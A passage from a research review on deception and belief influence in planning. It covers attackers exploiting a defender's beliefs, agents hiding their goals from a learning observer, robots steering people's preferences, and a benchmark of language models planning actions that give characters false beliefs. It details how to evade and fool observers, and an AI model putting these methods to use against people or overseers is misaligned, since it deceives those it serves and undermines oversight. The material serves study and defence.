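H measures how uncertain the defender will still be about whether the game is in state s, and Δ(s) is the difference in value between the best and worst choices in that state. The defender therefore ignores facts that wouldn't change what it does, as a driver watches the car ahead more closely than cars in other lanes.

If the defender keeps the sum below α at every step, its expected loss compared with seeing everything is at most α/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This guarantee holds only if the defender's beliefs match how the game unfolds. The defender assumes that its opponent follows the equilibrium strategy, so an opponent that departs from it can make those beliefs wrong without the defender noticing.

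Karabag and colleagues demonstrate this on an 11-by-11 grid. An attacker tries to reach the top row as far as possible from a defender who can move only along that row. At each step, the defender can measure either the attacker's horizontal or vertical position. Each sensor is right 70% of the time and otherwise gives a neighbouring position.

An attacker following the equilibrium strategy doesn't move sideways early, because the defender would have time to follow. The defender therefore expects no early sideways movement and mostly measures the attacker's height for the first six steps. The exploiting attacker moves sideways during those steps. At each step it works out what the defender believes, predicts the defender's move, and chooses the reply that leaves the defender worst off.

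| Situation | Defender's average score |
|---|---|
| Defender sees everything | −0.894 |
| Defender uses sensors, attacker plays as expected | −0.958 |
| Defender uses sensors, attacker exploits its beliefs | −2.876 |

The score is the negative of the distance between the players when the attacker arrives, slightly discounted for time. Limited sensors alone hurt the defender only slightly, but the attacker's unexpected moves tripled the distance.

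Turning on the right sensor later doesn't immediately correct the defender's beliefs. Suppose the defender is 98% sure that the attacker is in column 6 and gives column 7 the other 2%. The attacker is actually in column 7, and the sensor reads 7. Assume the sensor's errors fall equally on both sides. That reading then has a probability of 0.7 if the attacker is in column 7 and 0.15 if it is in column 6. Bayes' rule raises the defender's belief in column 7 only to about 9%, so the defender treats the accurate reading as a probable error. In the experiment, the defender's beliefs did become more accurate as it used the horizontal sensor more, but by then it had started moving too late.

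The attacker's method looks only one step ahead, which limits the deceptions it can find. In another of Karabag and colleagues' examples, an attacker secretly goes left or right at the start. The defender expects the attacker to go right, so it uses its one sensor to check a different fact that matters only for choosing its reply. If the attacker goes left, the sensor's correct reading leads the defender to the wrong reply every time. An attacker looking one step ahead still goes right because it assumes normal play will resume immediately, whereas one looking two steps ahead would go left.

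In 100 randomly generated games, the attacker did better when it exploited the defender's beliefs, whichever method the defender used to choose its sensors. Having more sensors helped the defender. But the attacker had an unusual advantage because it knew every reading the defender received, so it could calculate the defender's exact belief.

### An observer that retrains after each journey

An observer that repeatedly makes the same mistake can learn from it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, study an agent that tries to hide its destination over many journeys. The observer is a neural network initially trained on honest, shortest-path journeys. On each new journey, it sees the first 40% to 60% of the route and assigns a probability to each of five possible goals. It then receives the full route and the true goal, and updates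 its weights once. The agent receives the probabilities the observer assigned.

A simple agent uses those probabilities to revise its policy after each journey. Its reward is higher when the observer gives the true goal a low probability, and lower when the observer's probabilities are far from equal. But this agent is always behind, because it improves its policy against the observer it has just met, and by the next journey the observer has learned from the last one. Cao and colleagues call this adaptation lag.

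The method, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), adds a second, slower update. The agent starts from a policy with weights θ₀ and adapts it after each of M journeys. It then evaluates the final policy and adjusts θ₀ so that the same adaptation should work better in the next block of journeys, which starts from the new θ₀. The main experiments use M = 2.

The paper's theoretical argument concerns how θ₀ affects the agent's loss, L, after both sides have updated. Write φ for the observer's weights, and let the subscript 1 mark values after one journey. Then

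$$\frac{dL(\theta_1,\phi_1)}{d\theta_0}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_1}\frac{\partial\theta_1}{\partial\theta_0}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi_1}\frac{\partial\phi_1}{\partial\theta_0}$$

The first term describes how the starting policy affects the adapted policy. The second describes how the agent's journey changes what the observer learns, and how that affects the agent. An agent that follows both terms anticipates the observer's learning, as a LOLA agent does.

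Cao and colleagues tested DeMP on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100, in 100 runs of 400 journeys each, with a different random seed for each run. They compared it with an honest agent, two earlier deceptive planners and the simple agent that only reacts. Throughout the journeys, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability under DeMP than under any other method. DeMP's routes were slightly longer.

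Anticipation may not have produced this result. The update in the experiments appears to leave out the second term, and it simplifies the first to save computation. The agent also couldn't calculate the second term from the observer's probabilities alone, because that term depends on the observer's weights and learning rule. DeMP may instead have succeeded because its behaviour was more varied. Its routes spread into new clusters over the 400 journeys, while the reactive agent's stayed close together. With M = 1, DeMP did about as well as the reactive agent, and very large values of M made it adapt too slowly.

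In a further test, a pirate tried to intercept the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer considered most likely. Cao and colleagues took the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 journeys, and ran 100 trials at each stage. Capture rates rose for every method as the observers learned, but most slowly for DeMP.

Like Zhao's police agent, DeMP learns from the observer's probabilities, which a real opponent would rarely reveal. The observer was also a fairly weak learner, because it updated only once per journey and only on the latest route. The paper is inconsistent about whether the true goal changed between journeys. If it stayed the same, the observer could have learned to identify it without looking at the route.

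### Noticing behaviour that fits no model

Cao's observer can learn because someone tells it the truth after each journey. An agent that is never told the truth and can't reason as deeply as its opponent needs another defence. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) gives such an agent an alarm that goes off when the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any of the agent's models.

The main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers some of it to a receiver, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender either makes random offers or wants to keep at least 0.1 or 0.5 for itself. A sender of the second kind opens with a low offer and raises it after a rejection, so the receiver should reject low offers. Rejecting a random sender's offer doesn't raise later offers, so the receiver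 should accept every offer.

A sender that can model the receiver exploits this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that it is random, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver can't detect the trick with Bayes' rule, because the rule only compares the kinds of sender the receiver already considers, and this kind isn't among them. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so twelve offers of 0.1 are as probable as any other twelve. The high opening offer is unlikely under the receiver's other models, so the receiver keeps believing that the sender is random.

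The alarm runs two checks on each model in every round. The first tests whether the sequence of offers looks typical of that model. The receiver simulates 200 sequences from the model, compresses each with gzip, and compares their compressed sizes with that of the real sequence. A string of identical offers compresses much better than most random sequences. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with its earnings in simulated games. Two settings, δ for the first check and ω for the second, determine how far the real result may fall from the middle of the simulated ones. With δ = 0.1, for example, the real sequence's compressed size must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated sizes. The receiver permanently rules out any model that fails either check.

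When no model remains, the receiver rejects every offer for the rest of the game. This hurts both players, but the threat can change the sender's behaviour before the receiver carries it out. The sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows what would trigger the rejections.

With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's by more than 40%. The senders still pretended to be random, but had to vary their offers and include some generous ones. Without the alarm, a deceptive sender left the receiver about 0.1 per round. Against a sender that wanted to keep at least 0.1, the best alarm settings doubled the receiver's income, though some settings cut it by more than half. A sender that wanted to keep at least 0.5 would lose too much by imitating a random sender for long. Against this sender, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only when δ and ω were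 both 0.1. At stricter settings, both players usually ended up with very little.

A second game shows a less destructive response. A row player and a column player choose simultaneously in each of 12 rounds, playing one of two versions of the game. The row player may know which version it is, but the column player does not. The column player loses whatever the row player wins, and neither learns the score until the end.

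| Row player's winnings | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, an honest row player chooses top. The column player infers that this is game 1 and chooses middle, so both score zero. A deceptive row player opens with bottom, as if this were game 2. The column player then chooses left and loses 4. A column player that reasons more deeply recognizes the deception and chooses right, so the row player loses 2 when it plays bottom.

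The deceiver is now the one that can't model its opponent's behaviour. With the alarm, it notices that the column player's choices don't fit its model and switches to the row with the best worst case. In game 1 that row is top. The column player's best reply is middle, and both score zero. Because top is also the honest choice, the alarm ends the exploitation without either player having to punish the other.

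### Planning around one's own belief updates

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to protect a robot that expects others to mislead it. In the main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road who may be on foot or riding a Segway. In the model, a pedestrian can cross in either direction at up to 2 metres per second, while a Segway rider can cross at up to 8 metres per second but in only one direction. The car may leave too little room if it trusts its current belief about which one it is facing, but it may never get past if it prepares for everything either might do.

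Like Huang and Zhu, Hu and colleagues make beliefs part of the state. Here the car plans with its own future belief, b, as well as the physical state, x. Leaving out random disturbances, the value of a situation is

$$V(x,b)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max\big\{\ell(x),\;\max_{u}\,\min_{v\in\mathcal U(x,b)}V(x',b')\big\}\Big\}$$

Here g is negative if the car has crashed or left the road, and ℓ is at least zero once the car has reached its destination. The car chooses u to maximize the value, and the person chooses v to minimize it. Each pair of choices leads to a new physical state, x′, and a new belief, b′. If V is at least zero, the car has a strategy that gets it to its destination safely, whatever the person does within the set 𝒰.

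The set 𝒰 contains every action open to any type of person to which the car gives a probability above a small threshold, ε. The guarantee therefore depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which is that nobody acts in a way that fits only types below the threshold. If later evidence raises an excluded type's probability above ε, its actions return to 𝒰, and the car takes this possibility into account when it plans.

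The calculation accounts for deception because the simulated person can choose movements that keep the car uncertain. It can also favor actions by the car that make the person reveal information. In one simulation, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car turned left, which led the person to move in a direction that a rider couldn't. This movement identified the person as a pedestrian, and the car then turned right and passed safely in front of them.

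Hu and colleagues compared this car with three others. An optimistic car plans for the most likely type, a contingency car ignores types that currently seem improbable, and a robust car always prepares for every type. In a simplified version of the crossing that a computer can solve almost exactly, the Deception Game car and the robust car had no failures in 1,000 trials, while the optimistic car failed in 11%. The Deception Game car averaged 4.73 seconds, compared with 6.27 for the robust car and 4.49 for the optimistic one. When people broke the inference hypothesis, the Deception Game car failed in 3.3% of trials and the robust car still had no failures.

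The full version also includes nine possible destinations for the person. It is too large to solve exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained the policies by reinforcement learning against an adversary. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the car failed and, in brackets, the percentage in which it failed or ran out of time.

| Person's behaviour | Optimistic | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
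|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads within the hypothesis | 40.7 (40.7) | 31.2 (39.5) | 22.3 (84.6) | 5.7 (5.9) |
| Misleads and may break the hypothesis | 62.5 (62.5) | 51.3 (53.6) | 8.1 (84.4) | 36.4 (36.4) |
| Tries to cause a crash but ignores the car's beliefs | 5.2 (5.2) | 1.5 (2.3) | 7.4 (81.2) | 1.0 (1.5) |

The Deception Game car did much better than the others when people did only what it had assumed they could do. It still failed 5.7% of the time, which shows that its guarantee doesn't hold when training is approximate. When people could do things the car had ruled out, its failure rate rose to 36.4%. The robust car failed far less often in that case, but mostly because it stopped and waited until time ran out.

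Hu and colleagues also applied the method to a car whose beliefs come from Motion Transformer, a large neural network that predicts how traffic will move. The simulated adversary learned to change these predictions sharply by making small changes to its driving. In a scene based on a real intersection, the Deception Game car crossed safely, while a car that simply replanned after each new prediction crashed. The main evaluation used only one intersection, so it is weak evidence about traffic in general.

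### False alarms and other costs

Defences against deception can also do harm when the partner is honest. In the ultimatum game, a receiver with no alarm accepted every offer from an honest random sender and earned about 0.5 per round. With the alarm at loose settings, the receiver earned about 0.4, because it sometimes mistook the sender for a deceiver and rejected all further offers.

The checks make false alarms hard to avoid. Roughly one honest result in five falls outside the allowed range when a setting is 0.1, and about three in five do when it is 0.3. The risk builds up because the receiver repeats the checks every round and never reinstates a model that has failed. In simulations, the probability of a false alarm stayed below 0.5 when both settings were 0.1 but approached 1 at the strictest settings.

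With loose settings, the receiver gains about 0.1 per round from the alarm against the easier kind of deceiver and loses about 0.1 against an honest random sender. On those figures, the alarm is worth having only if such deceivers are at least as common as honest random senders. A partner that is unexpectedly generous, or more erratic than the receiver's models allow, can also trigger the alarm. *ℵ-IPOMDP* suggests replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of confidence, so that the receiver could respond more mildly to weak evidence.

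Cao's observer retrains without punishing anyone, but it has to misjudge some destinations before it improves, and it must find out the true destination of each journey.

The Deception Game car performs well around honest people. When the simulated person walked or rode towards a destination, with some random variation, the car failed in 0.5% of trials and failed or ran out of time in 0.7%, compared with 5.2% and 54.5% for the robust car. The designer sets the balance between speed and preparedness by choosing ε. As ε approaches zero, the car prepares for every behaviour and becomes as slow as the robust one. A higher ε makes it faster but leaves it unprepared for more behaviour.

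An alarm might help with that weakness by switching the car to the robust policy when someone does what only a dismissed type would do. The car would then drive slowly and cautiously only in the few encounters that seem to need it, but by the time the alarm went off, it might be too close to stop.

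## Changing beliefs in order to cooperate

Suppose the observer in the chase is a colleague who needs to know which stranger is the police officer, and who interprets movement as the thief did. Zhao's planning rule needs only one change: the value of being taken for police, which was −1.5 in the earlier worked example, becomes +1.5. At long range, a step straight towards the colleague then scores about 1, a sideways step about 0.5 and a step away about zero. The agent now approaches where it used to retreat, because approaching makes its identity easiest to infer.

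A cooperative agent tries to make an observer's average belief in the truth rise faster, while an agent that hides something from a well-informed observer can at best keep that average from rising. The cooperative agent still has to plan, because the most efficient way to do a task is often ambiguous to someone watching.

### Motion that reveals a goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's path. A predictable path is the one an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. A legible path lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. When a robot hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together, a straight path is usually predictable, but its first half could lead to either object.

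Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who expects efficient movement. This observer infers goals by the formula given earlier for deceptive path planning, except that the cost of a path can be something other than its length. A legible planner raises the observer's belief in the true goal instead of lowering it, by maximising

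$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int P(G^{*}\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

where G* is the true goal and P is the observer's belief in it after seeing the path ξ from the start S to its position at time t. The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, so that revealing the goal early counts for more.

For example, suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the target is at (1, 4) and the other object is at (−1, 4). The observer at first considers both objects equally likely to be the target, and measures cost by distance. The legible path in the table passes through (1, 1), (1.5, 2) and (1.5, 3), bending away from the other object.

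| Share of the time elapsed | Belief in the target, straight path | Belief in the target, legible path |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| One half | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 0.83 |

After a quarter of the time, an observer watching the bent path has learned more than one watching the straight path learns by halfway. The bent path is 13% longer.

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. It exaggerates its motion without being programmed to, and does so more strongly when the objects are closer together. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since any bend would suggest one of its neighbours. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) shows that the same formalism also covers deception.

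To test the two definitions, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it was given. The average score was 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Guessing at a random moment would have averaged 2.5. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found signs that legible motion also made physical collaboration more fluent.

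### Observers who expect something else

Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected. The supposedly predictable path scored higher for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The planner needs to know what the observer considers efficient, and here that differed from one observer to the next.

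The planner can also exaggerate too much. In Dragan and Srinivasa's two-goal example, bending the path further always raises the calculated score, because the modelled observer considers only two explanations. A real observer may decide that the robot is broken or going somewhere else. The researchers therefore set a limit, β, on the path's cost. In a study with 297 usable responses, people identified the goal best at β = 40, and raising the limit as far as 320 brought no further benefit. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were more confident and more often right at 40 than at 320, where more of them thought the robot was heading for neither object.

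Even an observer with the right expectations may not see the signal. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that earlier planners assumed an observer who sees the robot's whole configuration. But a person watches from one place, and a motion that bends towards them may look almost straight. *Show or Tell?* (2020) examines a similar mismatch between what teachers and learners perceive. It reports that the mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

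### Showing a task instead of just doing it

A demonstrator may want to convey more than a destination, such as which actions are safe. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model this in three steps, where R is what the task rewards and j is a path:

$$P_{\text{do}}(j\mid R)\;\rightarrow\;P_{\text{observe}}(R\mid j)\propto P_{\text{do}}(j\mid R)\,P(R)\;\rightarrow\;P_{\text{show}}(j\mid R)\propto P_{\text{observe}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}$$

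The first step describes someone who simply does the task, usually efficiently. The second describes an observer who uses Bayes' rule to work out R from the path. In the third, the demonstrator chooses paths that lead this observer to the correct R, and α sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers the clearest paths.

Suppose people heading for X take route 1 with probability 0.6 and route 2 with probability 0.4. People heading for Y take route 1 with probability 0.5, route 2 with probability 0.1, and a third route otherwise. If the observer initially considers X and Y equally likely, the probability it assigns to X rises to 0.55 after seeing route 1 and to 0.8 after seeing route 2. A demonstrator heading for X takes route 2 with probability 0.59 when α = 1 and 0.82 when α = 4.

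In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the rest earned one if a partner who watched them could then find it. Two of the goals had a clearer and a less clear route, and each of these goals came up three times. The people with partners took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, and the others 1.05 times. The people with partners also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, where the model predicted no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that swerving may have emphasised that they were then heading directly for the goal.

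The second experiment had 58 participants and a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and white tiles were always safe. People who were showing wandered across several safe colours and revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. These paths also helped a standard inverse-planning program learn which colours were safe, even though it assumed that the demonstrator was just doing the task.

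Players lost no points for the extra steps in those detours. In a later experiment by Ho and colleagues in *Communication in Action*, 80 people lost 1 point for each step and 10 points for landing on a red tile. Green tiles could launch a player over the next square, which worked 75% of the time if the tiles were "strong" and 25% of the time if they were "weak". All the green tiles in a round were the same type. Players who tried to jump over a red tile therefore lost an average of 2.5 points in red-tile penalties with strong tiles and 7.5 with weak ones.

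An observer can become more confident that the tiles are strong even after seeing a player's jump fail. If the observer considers only the outcome, the failure lowers its belief in "strong" from 0.5 to 0.25. Suppose, for illustration, that the observer also thinks a player who knows the tiles are strong would risk the jump 60% of the time, and one who knows they are weak only 10% of the time. Its belief then rises to 0.67, because the decision to jump is stronger evidence than the failure.

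People trying to inform a partner did jump more, and more of their jumps were risky. When 320 other people watched the recordings, the odds of correctly judging the tiles were about 2.3 times as high for demonstrations meant to inform. Demonstrators gained 50 points if their partner judged correctly and lost 50 otherwise, so a jump with an expected penalty of 2.5 points was worthwhile if it raised the partner's chance of being right by more than 2.5 percentage points. Demonstrators with less at stake would have less reason to take the risk.

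### Coordinating with a partner

Agents that share a task can also use beliefs about each other to stay out of each other's way. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* describes an agent that keeps separate estimates of its own beliefs and its partner's. Like other active inference agents, it chooses actions that it expects to bring preferred observations and reduce its uncertainty. It searches three steps ahead, predicting what both agents will observe and how their beliefs will change for each combination of its partner's likely action and its own.

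In one test, two agents had to swap corners on a three-by-three grid. Their shortest paths crossed in the centre, where a collision would trap them both. When neither agent had a model of the other, both went through the centre and got stuck. When one had the model, it predicted its partner's route and went around. In the other test, both agents knew where one apple was. Without the model, they raced for it and only one could eat. An agent with the model looked elsewhere instead and found a second apple.

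These were single illustrations, not averages over repeated runs. Only one agent ever had the model, and its designers told it its partner's goals. The agents without the model treated the other's next move as random, so simply predicting that the other would take the shortest path would also have prevented the collision. The planner can represent how its actions change its partner's beliefs, but neither task required it to change them.

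Work from 2026 on unfamiliar partners also doesn't measure whether an agent changes its partner's beliefs. Ni and colleagues use a signalling game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob guesses the number or passes, then learns the answer. There are 24 ways to pair each number with a different signal, and each Alice has already settled on one of them with a different Bob. As the number of training partners grew, a single policy trained on all of them adapted less well than their method, which switches between specialists. The score depends on how quickly Bob's beliefs about Alice improve, not on any change in what Alice believes. Callaghan and colleagues' study of a card-sorting learner comes closer to measuring belief change, because the learner's remarks led teachers to choose more informative cards.

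A robot can also steer a person into revealing their goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for situations in which people with different goals would act differently. They score each situation by how much the expected actions disagree, added up over every pair of goals:

$$M(s,H)=\sum_{i<j}D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(a\mid s,H),\,\bar\pi_{g_j}(a\mid s,H)\big)$$

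Here s is the situation, H is the history, π̄ gives the probability that someone with a particular goal takes each action a, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Making pancakes and making muffins both start with mixing batter, so watching a person mix reveals little about which they are making. If the robot mixes the batter itself, the person might next fetch a frying pan or a muffin tin. If a pancake cook would fetch the pan with probability 0.9 and a muffin cook with probability 0.1, seeing the person fetch the pan raises the robot's estimate of the probability that they are making pancakes from 0.5 to 0.9.

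The planner balances this information against progress on the task. Ghose and colleagues tested it in a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, both in simulation and with real robots. The planner identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. The robot needs a list of possible goals and examples of how people pursue each one, and it assumes that the person won't change goals midway. It updates its beliefs based on the person's actions and chooses when those actions will be most informative.

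### Learning how people learn

Zhao's police agent learned belief dynamics from a simulated thief whose true beliefs it could read. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, by Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), a robot arm learns how people come to understand the way it moves, without direct access to their beliefs. It then uses this knowledge to teach them faster.

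The person's understanding is a list of numbers, θ, such as how strongly the arm responds to a command and how far it drifts to one side. Tian and colleagues look for a learning rule, f, and a starting point, θ⁰, that make the person's recorded commands as probable as possible:

$$\max_{f,\,\theta^{0}}\sum_t\log P(u^t\mid x^t;\theta^t)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^{t+1}=f(\theta^{0},x^{0:t+1},u^{0:t})$$

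Here x is the arm's state and u is the person's command. If someone gradually starts steering left to correct a drift to the right, the best-fitting rule is one in which they are learning about the drift. The rule is a transformer, a neural network that works well on sequences. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers assume that people choose roughly the best command given their current understanding. They also use simple equations for the arm's movement and the person's aims, so they can compute that best command directly.

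The robot's planning problem then includes the learned rule, with θ as part of the state. The robot's reward decreases as the error in the person's understanding grows and as the robot intervenes more. The arm's movement is the average of the robot's command and the person's.

With simulated learners, this robot taught almost as well as one that knew the true learning rule. It usually stopped intervening once the learner understood the arm. It kept intervening only with a learner that ignored small errors, which the robot could never fully correct.

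Tian and colleagues then collected data from 12 people and tested the robot on 10 others, all with technical backgrounds. Participants steered a seven-jointed arm around a diamond by pointing a finger at a webcam. The researchers added a drift in one of two directions. Each participant made three attempts of about a minute at one drift with the robot teaching, and three at the other without teaching. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot was teaching, but they did not report better control or understanding. The researchers suggest a minute was too short for people to notice. The robot was still contributing to the movement while they measured the commands, so the result doesn't show how well people would have done alone afterwards.

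The robot taught by exaggerating the drift at first, which can help a person learn the true drift faster. Suppose the arm really drifts by 0.15 and the person starts by assuming no drift. After each move, the person closes 20% of the gap between their estimate and what they see. Two normal moves raise the estimate to 0.05, while two moves with the drift doubled raise it to 0.11.

The same lesson would make a faster learner overshoot the truth. A person who closes 40% of the gap would reach 0.19 after the two exaggerated moves. Tian and colleagues used one average learning rule for everyone but acknowledge that individuals may learn differently. They also warn that if people have a bias the method does not allow for, such as short-sightedness, the network will adjust its learning rule to compensate, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways.

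### Helpers that prefer a particular belief

In those lessons, the robot tried to teach people how it actually moves. Tian and colleagues also simulated robots that changed what people wanted. In one case, a person steers the arm to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. In another, the person wants to reach straight for a cup, although reaching from above is more likely to produce a good grasp.

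The robot was rewarded only for doing the task well and intervening little. Changing the simulated person's mind helped with both aims, so the robot pushed hard early on, until the person adopted its goal or preference. After that, it needed to help less. A robot that assumed people never change their minds didn't push hard enough to persuade the person. After repeated conflicts, it gave up and let the person steer.

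These results depend on the assumption that the robot knows best. If the robot had wrongly judged a tray to be full, the same planner would have led the person away from a good choice. The person would then have stopped resisting, removing a sign of the error. The robot's accuracy alone does not determine whether such steering is help or manipulation.

A self-driving car's interests can differ from those of the person it influences. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) consider a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. A driver who learns that the car always gives way may stop letting it in. The car therefore estimates how strongly the driver believes it is defensive, as a number φ from 0 to 1, and tries to keep φ from getting too high.

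The car separates this slow-changing belief from the driver's strategy of the moment, such as how much the driver cares about getting ahead compared with avoiding a collision. It infers the strategy from the driver's actions, and the belief from both those actions and how assertively the car itself has recently merged. It then plans with a cost that includes

$$\beta\,C_{\text{influence}}+(1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}$$

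When β is 1, the car's controller optimizes only for keeping its influence, and when β is 0, only for transparency. Earlier controllers kept their influence by being unpredictable, and Mun and colleagues found that this narrowed safety margins and reduced trust. In their user study, people trusted the new controller significantly more than the earlier ones, and it performed the task about as well.

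The driver's belief that the car will give way may be accurate. The car can then lower that belief honestly only by giving way less often, which changes the driver's options as well as the driver's beliefs. The driver may trust this car more than an erratic one and still be worse off than with a car that always gives way.

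## Language models that arrange what others come to believe

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and most have no separate part for tracking what others believe. *EpiAgent* (2026) adds one that infers other players' private information, such as the card they hold, but leaves beliefs about beliefs to future work. Researchers can still test whether a model without such a part can plan how to change someone's belief.

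Most tests of theory of mind in language models instead ask questions like the one about Sally's marble. To answer correctly, a model reads a finished story and works out what Sally saw. To cause her false belief, it would have to plan the events itself by letting her see the marble in one place, getting her out of the room, and only then moving it. The same actions in a different order would fail. When the goal involves several beliefs, a planner also has to make them all hold at once, while a test can ask about them one at a time. An action that produces one belief can prevent another. For example, bringing Sally back to see who is in the room might also show her that the marble is gone.

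### Moving people and objects instead of talking

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Ben Slater and colleagues give a model a list of facts to make true, some of them about what characters believe. The model can move itself, the characters and objects between rooms, put objects in containers or take them out, and change an object's properties, such as a laptop's charge. It can't talk to the characters. They see everything that happens in their own room and nothing elsewhere, and they believe only what they have seen.

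In one example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, while Olivia believes that the laptop is in the break room. Three steps are enough:

| Step | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia believes it is |
|---|---|---|
| Take Olivia and the laptop to the break room | Break room | Break room |
| Send Olivia to the cafeteria | Break room | Break room |
| Take the laptop to reception | Reception | Break room |

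If the last two steps swap places, Olivia watches the laptop leave and the plan fails.

Other goals involve second-level beliefs, which Slater and colleagues call second-order. Suppose Olivia and Liam both see the laptop go into a desk drawer, and the model then moves it to a filing cabinet. If Olivia is away during the move and Liam is watching, Liam correctly believes that Olivia has a false belief. If Liam is away and Olivia is watching, she knows where the laptop is, but Liam wrongly believes that she still thinks it is in the drawer.

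A basic goal takes one of six forms. Two are a true or false belief about the world, and the other four nest one true or false belief inside another. Each form can concern a person's room, an object's room, an object's container or an object's property, which gives 24 basic goals. The researchers added 64 pairs and 32 triples of basic goals, for a total of 120 goals. They set each one in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, which produced 600 tasks. In 440 of them, at least one belief had to be false.

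Six models attempted every task. Forty people attempted 15 tasks each, covering every task once. In a pilot, people used text, as the models did, and performed unexpectedly badly. The main study therefore let participants drag pictures of people and objects between rooms, and required them to pass two practice tasks first.

### Results for true and false beliefs

The table gives the percentage of tasks each group or model completed. The last column covers questions about the same false-belief situations, where passing required getting every answer right. The percentages are calculated from the counts and differences that Slater and colleagues report.

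| | True beliefs | False beliefs | Questions about the false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89 | 55 | – |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86 | 0 | 7 |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants at inducing false beliefs, and it matched them at inducing true ones. But it completed only 60% to 70% of the false-belief tasks that combined three or more basic goals.

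Every planner had more trouble creating false beliefs than true ones, because a false belief requires hiding something from a character as well as showing it something. The two Haiku models completed nearly nine in ten true-belief tasks and almost no false-belief ones. A model that does everything in view of every character would produce a similar pattern, so success with true beliefs is weak evidence of planning around what others know.

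Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rates correspond to odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) of 1.8 with true beliefs and 0.9 with false ones, a ratio of about a half. For the human participants, the ratio was about a seventh. The researchers' statistical analysis puts Sonnet's ratio at about a sixth, but this exaggerates the gap. The analysis lets the effect of falsehood change with the number of basic goals in a task, and the figure of a sixth applies to a task with none.

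Slater and colleagues find it encouraging that models are worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, since harmful plans are more likely to depend on false beliefs. But for GPT-5, the strongest model, the gap was only eight percentage points.

Sonnet, Opus and Gemini were much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at producing them. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, but it often succeeded at only one of the two on a given task. It completed 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, and failed 62 whose questions it got right. A test made only of questions would therefore have poorly predicted which beliefs GPT-5 could produce.

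Human performance also varied less across the five settings than GPT-5's. On false-belief tasks, the pass rate in each setting typically differed from the five-setting average by about two percentage points for humans and four for GPT-5. Each setting had only 88 of these tasks, so chance alone could produce a spread of four points. A combined analysis of all the models, however, found somewhat better results in the hotel and worse ones at the wedding, although the underlying goals were the same.

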